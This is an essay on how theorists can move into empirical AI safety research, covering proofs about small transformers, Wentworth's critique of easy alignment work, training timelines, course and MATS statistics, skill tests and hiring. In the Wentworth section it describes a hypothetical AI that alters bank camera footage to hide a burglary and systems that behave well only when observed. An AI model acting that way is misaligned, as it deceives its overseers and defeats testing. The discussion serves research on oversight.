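Wanting an exact definition before measuring anything serves theorists well in mathematics but causes trouble in experiments. Suppose a theorist in 2022 had defined in-context learning as the difference in loss between two positions and spent a year proving theorems about that difference. The theorems would have been correct, but they would have had little to do with learning from examples.

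Theory can be very useful once people know what needs explaining. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training in a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters. Their experiments showed that only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. The researchers could choose a good theorem because others had observed these heads years earlier.

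Mathematicians may also give up on an effect too quickly when they find an exception, because one counterexample refutes a conjecture. Most empirical claims are about what usually happens, and an exception may show what the effect depends on. Yin and Steinhardt gave models examples with shuffled labels. Adding a function vector then restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B. That model's attention heads are unusually narrow for its size (80 dimensions instead of 128), so Yin and Steinhardt suggested that head width matters. This is only a guess, but it is easy to test.

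Liu thinks publishing culture encourages people to discard messy effects. In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (2025), he admits that he drops many effects that fascinate him because he can't turn them into a paper. He has started posting such incomplete observations on his blog so that others can connect them.

Clean toy problems are tempting, but their results may not hold in larger models. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally, so a researcher who studied only that model would have missed the main finding. Toy models have also been useful here, since researchers first found induction heads in two-layer models. Liu defends toy models in *What's the difference* (2026), arguing that an effect in a small model may grow, shrink or turn into a different effect in a large one. He is betting that many will grow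 or transform. A theorist working on a toy problem could write down which of these outcomes they expect and check one larger model early.

The last habit is treating a null result as a failure. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda described sparse autoencoders as the field's biggest bet and said they hadn't met initial expectations, while simple probes had done surprisingly well. The result was disappointing, but it helped people decide what to work on.

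A null result is convincing only if the experiment could have found an effect. Şahin and colleagues' result is persuasive because the drop to 13.3% shows that their training suppressed copying. If the model had still copied as well as the ordinary one, its good scores on other tasks would have meant nothing. They also list the training variants that didn't work, so other researchers can avoid repeating them.

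### How much rigour the subject allows

Jaffe and Quinn accepted speculation in mathematics but wanted authors to label it clearly. Thurston, in his reply, judged progress by how well people understand mathematics and thought that a narrow focus on proving theorems could hinder it. An experimenter can agree with both views. Olsson and colleagues did much as Jaffe and Quinn recommended when they marked which of their claims had causal support and which had only correlations.

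Liu places physics between mathematics and AI research in rigour. He thinks AI is technically easier to study than physics, because researchers can observe every parameter and already know the smallest and largest parts of the system. Small-scale mechanisms must therefore explain large-scale behaviour, at least in principle. He says he has no idea how to find explanations that are also simple and useful, and this seems to be most of the difficulty. He compares the field to astronomy in the time of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of planets before Kepler found patterns in them and Newton found laws. For now, he would like people to describe phenomena carefully from many angles.

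The mathematician Spencer Becker-Kahn is more hopeful about a mathematical theory of interpretability, but doesn't think that AI is a branch of mathematics. Becker-Kahn thinks mathematicians will pick out the parts of the problem that suit their methods. Even a theorem about familiar objects such as matrices may contain new ideas and take a long time to develop. One critic replied that physicists do this all the time and call it science. Becker-Kahn and the critic disagree mostly about words, but a theorist still has to check that the part that suits mathematics also matters.

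### Proofs about a very small model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved guarantees in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Chan, who urged newcomers to touch reality, is a co-author. The team trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

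The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact answer but doesn't scale. Adding a fifth number to each input would make the proof take about 80 times as much computation, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows roughly 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

A shorter proof requires some understanding of the model. The team used ordinary interpretability methods to find out how the model works. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The team then proved that if such a model is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers in each, it is also right on the more complicated inputs built from them, so a computer only has to check the simple ones.

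Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. They assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible value:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
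| Also simplify two parts of the model | 61.0% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the errors this causes | 0.0003% | 4 million |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee gets worse. In the last row, the proof has to allow for the possibility that small errors in several matrices combine in the worst possible way, which they don't do in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, useful guarantees will be harder to prove for networks with dozens of layers.

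Another obstacle was that people had to write the proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to generate a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, this method gave meaningful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model, because the errors still build up.

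Compact proofs may be more useful for comparing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for assessing accuracy and simplicity together, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this. When their simplified version of the attention head was closer to the real one, the bound was tighter, even among proofs of the same length.

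### Wentworth's case against easy experiments

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report information it contains but does not show in its output. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for other work. Bob chooses an easier problem and produces a few tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. The field therefore fills up with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter.

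Wentworth also thinks that when people glimpse the hard part of a problem and see no way to begin, they turn to something easier and justify it afterwards. His example is sensor tampering. If an AI system guarding a bank alters the camera footage to hide a burglary, the people who test it will find nothing to correct.

This example is a problem for every kind of evidence listed at the start. Independent methods, successful predictions, replications and failed refutations all depend on cases that somebody can observe, so if a system behaves well only when people can check, all four could support the same false conclusion.

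*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, by a visiting statistical physicist, gives a numerical example of the limits of testing. The center, a theoretical research group in Berkeley, wants to understand a network's behaviour from its mechanism at least as well as one could by running it on many samples. To be 95% confident that a system does something terrible on fewer than one input in a million, testers need about three million samples with no failure. That bound is too weak for a system that billions of people will use for years, and no one could run enough samples to show that the rate is below 10⁻³⁰.

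Someone who understood the system might be able to show that disaster requires three separate failures, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is below 10⁻³⁰. But if one strange input can cause all three at once, they are not independent, and the probability is only guaranteed to be below 10⁻¹⁰.

Researchers in singular learning theory, another theoretical programme, use algebraic geometry to study how the shape of the loss around a network's parameters relates to what the network has learned.

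Wentworth believes that making progress on the hard problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. In his experience, physicists who understand these problems tend to see ways to start on them immediately. He would like them to form a community mostly separate from the current field. He gives no data for these views, and theoretically trained readers have an obvious reason to like them. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* adds that many people dismissed theoretical work on agents after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered it, essentially declared defeat. The commenter thinks any serious approach to alignment still needs what that work was trying to achieve.

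### What empiricists reply

Empiricists answer that a problem that is hopeless in the worst case can still be manageable in the cases that arise. For example, the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but some restricted versions have fast algorithms. Nobody has proved that eliciting latent knowledge is impossible for the networks people actually build, so Alice may have given up too early. Theorists also had objections to debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, but Akbir Khan and colleagues ran experiments and found that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers.

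*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a historical argument against an earlier version of ARC's programme. Basically all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, so progress in alignment will probably come the same way. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but people who build more capable models can usually see when they have failed, whereas Wentworth worries about failures that nobody can see.

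One later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems people can solve, and said he was wrong about checkable facts such as the technical background of MATS participants. Another found his account of flinching insightful, but thought that people with good research taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

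Nobody knows whether the failures that matter most will first show up in a milder form that experiments can detect. If they do, running many quick experiments is a good way to find them. Otherwise, somebody needs a theory, and people who try to build one are worth supporting even if they have little to show for years.

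## How long the gaps take to close, and how to tell

Estimates of how long newcomers need range from a few weeks to several years, mainly because they refer to different end points. Nanda wants people to start research as soon as possible. He allows at most a month (about 200 hours) for the basics, then two to four weeks of practice projects, then research sprints of one or two weeks. After six to eight weeks of full-time work, a newcomer should be ready to attempt real research, though probably not to do it well.

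Perez, who has a higher standard in mind, writes in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* that most people can reach a "good-to-great" level on his criteria with 6 to 18 months of trying. He began to meet some of the harder criteria only after five years of research. yams and colleagues report the employers' view that an Iterator hired from outside AI safety can need six months or more of extra training, and that most people take years to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully.

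| What the newcomer can do by then | Estimated time | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Run small interpretability experiments | Up to 1 month | Nanda |
| Begin research sprints | 6 to 8 weeks | Nanda |
| Publish at a top conference, with a mentor | A few months | Nanda |
| Work as an experimenter in a safety team | 6 months or more | yams and colleagues |
| Do well on most of a demanding supervisor's criteria | 6 to 18 months | Perez |
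| Contribute meaningfully to the field | Years | yams and colleagues |

The conference papers are less surprising than they look, because the people Nanda describes in his MATS group were new to interpretability, but many already knew how to program or do research.

### Other reasons why the estimates differ

Some skills take longer to learn because feedback on them comes more slowly. According to Nanda, people find out within minutes or hours whether their experiment code works, but they may need weeks to find out whether they were right to continue with a project, and months to find out whether a research idea was good. In six months of full-time work, someone who tests four pieces of code a day gets about 500 chances to learn from a coding mistake. If they decide every two weeks whether to continue a project, they make 13 such decisions, and if each new idea takes three months to try,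 they try two.

A mentor can supply the skills that take longest to learn while the newcomer picks up the quicker ones. Nanda suggests topics to his students, helps them choose experiments and presses them to drop projects that aren't working. He was surprised by how much a weekly meeting helped. Someone with this help can publish a good paper long before they could have chosen its topic themselves, so mentoring probably shortens the time to a first paper much more than the time to independence.

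Programmes also choose people who will learn quickly. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 got offers. How long this group takes to close the gaps is therefore a poor guide to how long an average applicant would take.

The time needed also depends on how many hours a week someone has. Someone with a teaching job and ten free hours a week would finish Nanda's 200 hours in 20 weeks. Perez doesn't say whether his 6 to 18 months means full-time work, but if it does, that is roughly 1,000 to 2,900 hours, and the same person would need between two and five and a half years.

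Finally, the people who give estimates are mostly those who succeeded. Suppose half of all newcomers need 8 months to become employable and the other half need 24, but everyone without a job after a year gives up. Every successful person will then report 8 months, although the true average is 16. Perez and Nanda have also supervised many people, which helps, but they too see less of those who left early.

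### What courses and mentoring programmes report

ARENA is a coding curriculum in machine learning for AI safety, which its staff also teach as a five-week course in London. The course has an optional week on neural networks, a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and a final week for a project. Participants rate their own skills out of 10 before and after:

| | September 2025 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
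|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Had or were working towards a doctorate | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| PyTorch | 5.1 to 7.1 | 4.9 to 7.4 | 4.3 to 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Evaluations | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Estimated weeks to learn the material alone | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The September group told ARENA that studying alone would have taken them 2.5 weeks for the basics of neural networks, 3.5 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.5 for evaluations. This adds up to 10.8 weeks for material the course covers in four. Evaluations seem to be the quickest of the four subjects to begin alone.

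These are guesses by people who had just finished a course they enjoyed, and nobody followed a similar group that studied alone. One participant in the May course told ARENA that the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than learning faster. Without the five weeks in London, people like that might never finish the material.

Self-ratings are also hard to interpret because people discover how much they didn't know as they learn. Some of the September participants said their first ratings had been too high, so they had improved more than their ratings show. When ARENA asked the January group about their first ratings, roughly equal numbers said they had been too high, too low and about right.

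The participants became much more confident about particular tasks than about whole subjects. By the end of the May course, they rated their ability to build a one-layer transformer from scratch at 9.2 and their interpretability skills at 6.4. This difference seems about right, since a person can learn to build a small transformer in a week but not to do interpretability research.

Job placements are even weaker evidence about skills. Six of the 26 people on the May course had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when it ended, but all six got their offers before it began.

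MATS is longer and more ambitious. Participants work on a research project with a mentor for about 12 weeks, and some stay on for an extension. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts how many had published since leaving. Of the 75 people who finished the sixth programme, 57 (76%) had published after about two years. Of the 87 who finished the ninth, 12 (14%) had published after about six months. Nanda's students may well be faster, but a newcomer shouldn't assume that publishing a paper within a few months is the norm, even after a highly selective programme.

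Across the sixth to eighth programmes, 75% of those who stayed for an extension later published, compared with 61% of those who didn't. The extra months presumably helped, although stronger researchers may have been more likely to stay. Of the 36 scholars in the spring 2024 extension, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Three quarters had released some kind of result, and conferences accepted 57% of those, so about 43% of the group had a conference paper.

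MATS reports that 80% of the graduates who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. Skill is only part of the reason. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni, 32 said they had gained research or technical skill from the programme, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than average.

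Other programmes are similar in length. LASR Labs puts participants in teams of three or four, and each team writes a paper in 13 weeks. Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* describes a shorter fellowship. Its participants have ranged from an 18-year-old computer science student to a physicist with a doctorate.

### Whether theorists take longer

None of the figures above give separate times for mathematicians, physicists and engineers. The closest evidence on academics comes from the May 2026 ARENA course, which had the most academic group so far. Participants came from fields including particle physics, neuroscience and epidemiology, and only four had worked as software engineers for over a year, compared with seven in January. They initially rated their PyTorch skills lower than the January group did, and their ratings rose slightly more (by 2.7 points, compared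 with 2.5). Academics may therefore start behind and learn just as fast. But most of these academics weren't theorists, and physicists and engineers may mean different things by 7 out of 10.

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* offers some indirect evidence. It compares mentors' ratings of 86 fellows by the type of referee who recommended them. The nine fellows with a referee from academic science, engineering or mathematics outside machine learning averaged 7.9 out of 10, while the others averaged 7.4. The 40 with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.2, compared with 7.7 for the rest. This gives no reason to think that outsiders do worse once MATS has accepted them, but nine people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and some of them may have been biologists rather than theorists.

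Dated personal accounts help only a little in estimating how long the gaps take to close. The two weeks described in *From Physics to AI Safety* are within Nanda's month for the basics, but the physicist had already worked on machine learning in industry. A string theorist without that experience might need much longer.

How long a theorist needs probably depends more on what they already know than on what their degree is called. Nanda's month is for people who know basic Python and are familiar with the main ideas of machine learning. A pure mathematician who has never programmed probably needs another four to eight weeks first, while a computational physicist who writes Python every day might finish the basics in two weeks. Knowing linear algebra probably saves days rather than months. These are guesses based on what each person would still have to learn.

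### A schedule for the first three months

The schedule below follows Nanda's time limits for someone working full-time. The goals for the end of each stage are partly guesses.

| Weeks | What to do | What to have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Write a small transformer, learn the main techniques, skim many papers and read one closely | A working transformer, and one experiment with each technique |
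| 5 to 8 | Do five or more projects of one to five days each | A log of results and a page on what went wrong in each project |
| 9 to 12 | Do two or three sprints of one to two weeks | A public write-up of the best one |

Nanda considers four techniques essential in the first month: linear probes, activation patching (replacing some of a model's activations with those from another input), using a ready-made sparse autoencoder, and finding the texts that most strongly activate part of a model. He thinks people should be able to code each one for a small model, with help from documentation and AI, and explain it correctly. People who want to work on evaluations could instead spend most of that month on ARENA's evaluation material, which covers deciding which dangers a test should detect, generating questions with a language model, and building agents in Inspect.

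The short projects should include both reproductions and open-ended exploration. For example, Nanda suggests repeating Marks and Tegmark's truth-probe work on a newer model, then trying to break the probes and repair them. Another suggestion is to take a model trained to keep a secret word and try as many methods as possible to find the word. Theorists may find the second project less comfortable because it has no theorem or published score to aim for, but Nanda advises everyone to do some projects of this kind.

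He recommends spending at least an hour after each project reviewing what worked, what didn't, and what to do differently. This is easy to skip when the next idea looks exciting, but a person who does eight projects without it may make the same mistake in all of them.

He also suggests exercises for research taste that give feedback within an hour on judgements that would otherwise take months to test. You can read a paper's introduction, predict the methods and main results, and then read on. If you have a mentor, you can write down what you expect them to say before each meeting, or rate a list of project ideas out of 10 before you see their ratings. Large disagreements are worth discussing. But the exercises with a mentor teach you to agree with that mentor, who may be wrong.

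### Tests for each skill

A newcomer who has finished a course still needs to know whether they have learned the skill. In the table below, entries in italics are untested guesses. The rest come from Nanda or Perez. Perez's figure of 6 to 18 months covers all his criteria, not just speed.

| Skill | Usual time, full-time | How to practise | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | Nanda: up to 1 month for the basics | Nanda: write a transformer from scratch | *Reproduce a published probe result in three days from the paper's description* |
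| Debugging | *2 to 4 months* | *Look for planted bugs and keep a log of real ones* | *Find 8 of 10 planted silent bugs, within an hour each* |
| Designing experiments | *3 to 6 months* | Nanda: spend five minutes listing ways the hypothesis could be false | *An experienced researcher finds no important control missing from three plans in a row* |
| Iterating quickly | Perez: 6 to 18 months | Nanda: projects of one to five days | Perez: you agree on an idea one day and know the next whether it worked |
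| Judging results | *1 year or more* | Nanda: predict a paper's results from its introduction | *Predictions you make with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time* |
| Working in a large codebase | Nanda: much longer than the basics | Nanda: program alongside more experienced people | *Colleagues accept several substantial changes with only minor corrections* |

For the first test, a newcomer could reproduce the truth probes of Poulis and colleagues, including the reversal in early layers on sentences with "not". This is a better test than most because many bugs would produce a score near 0.5, but few would produce the reversal in the right layers.

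Someone else has to plant the bugs for the debugging test, and a coding agent can do it. The agent makes 15 copies of a working training script, puts one silent bug in each of ten, and leaves five unchanged. The unchanged copies matter because anyone who knows a script has a bug will keep looking until they find one. The agent records its changes in a file you don't open, and you search for the bugs without AI help.

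Ten bugs are enough to separate weak debuggers from strong ones. Someone with a 50% chance of finding each bug has about a 5% chance of finding eight or more, compared with 93% for someone with a 90% chance of finding each. The result applies only to the kinds of bugs the agent included, so it helps to ask it for mistakes in the data, labels and scoring as well as in the model.

Predictions need a larger sample. Of 20 predictions made with 80% confidence, a well-calibrated person gets 16 right on average and has only a 3% chance of getting 12 or fewer. Someone who is right only 60% of the time gets 12 or fewer in 58% of such sets, so one set will miss many overconfident people. People can also pass easily by predicting only obvious things. This is harder to do when the predictions are about your own next experiments, and a colleague can check that they weren't trivial.

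A coding agent can get next-day results for a person who doesn't understand the code, so passing Perez's test no longer shows that someone can program. This is one reason to take the debugging test as well.

### How employers check

Timed coding tests are cheap, and both ARENA and MATS have used them to select people. yams and colleagues suggest that if two people get the same score, the one who finished sooner is the stronger Iterator. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares scores with later performance in three programmes whose applicants took the same test from the company CodeSignal. A random successful applicant had outscored a random unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, however, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, averaging about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23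 to 0.05.

Coding skill may still matter. Mentors rated only the people who got in, and anyone who got in despite a low coding score probably had some other strength, which would hide a real benefit of coding well. The ratings are also crude. Mentors rate research execution, domain skill, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission separately, but MATS found that one overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation. MATS also reports that in summer 2023, when mentors rated how enthusiastic they were about each scholar continuing their research, they gave 94% of scholars at least 7 out of 10.

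The coding test may still find good people whom other methods miss. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that 14 applicants reached the last stage only because of their coding scores. Mentors wanted five of them, but none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced in the usual way.

In the same analysis, half of an applicant's score for empirical research depended on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. Within technical ability, mathematics was worth 7% of the total score, compared with 17.5% for machine-learning engineering and 10.5% for software engineering. Research experience that was distant from the project counted for 60% of its value, so an excellent algebraist could lose 20 of the 50 points for research.

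According to MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, among the remaining applicants, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher went with about three times the odds of an interpretability mentor wanting the applicant, other scores being equal. A higher mathematics score made little difference to mentors who evaluate dangerous capabilities. Interpretability mentors chose only 41 applicants, so the exact figure is uncertain. It also measures mentors' preferences rather than how well applicants later did, and a mentor who values mathematics may overlook a weakness in debugging until the project starts.

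Work trials, such as Nanda's ten-hour research task, test the job more directly. Some organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people as a long fellowship but would produce less finished research. Four weeks is enough to see whether someone can get experiments running and learn from them. It allows perhaps two decisions about whether to continue a project, which is too few to reveal much about research taste.

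Take-home tasks seem to measure something that application scores don't. When 87 applicants did a task designed by Anthropic, their results correlated at only 0.05 with MATS's overall application score. The interval ran from −0.17 to 0.26, and the 87 had already passed earlier stages, so the correlation among all applicants could be stronger.

Public projects let employers see finished work. Nanda considers them the best credential for both doctoral students and independent researchers, and says a strong enough record can reduce interviews to a check for warning signs. MATS found in its two most recent groups that earlier publications were the best single predictor of later ones. A public project is most convincing when it includes the code, the failed attempts and an honest account of its limits, because an AI can now write a polished report on weak work.

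Employers rely heavily on references from people they trust but give little weight to ordinary academic ones. One of MATS's interviewees complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Nanda thinks exaggeration makes most references useless unless the employer knows the referee. MATS's interviewees suggested a standard form on which mentors would rate research taste, speed, communication and independence. This might help, but a mentor's overall impression could still influence all four ratings.

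Chance plays a large part in all of these methods. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that everything recorded about applicants explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three programmes. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks a skill, and they may learn more from the tests in the table above.

A theorist who knows nobody in the field can work towards a public project and a reference at the same time. Nanda suggests writing to a paper's first author, who usually has more time than the famous last author, and asking for a short conversation instead of formal mentorship. He recommends including some work that builds on the paper. Even a three-day reproduction with one new result gives the author something specific to reply to. If the author later supervises a longer project, they can describe the newcomer's work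 to an employer.
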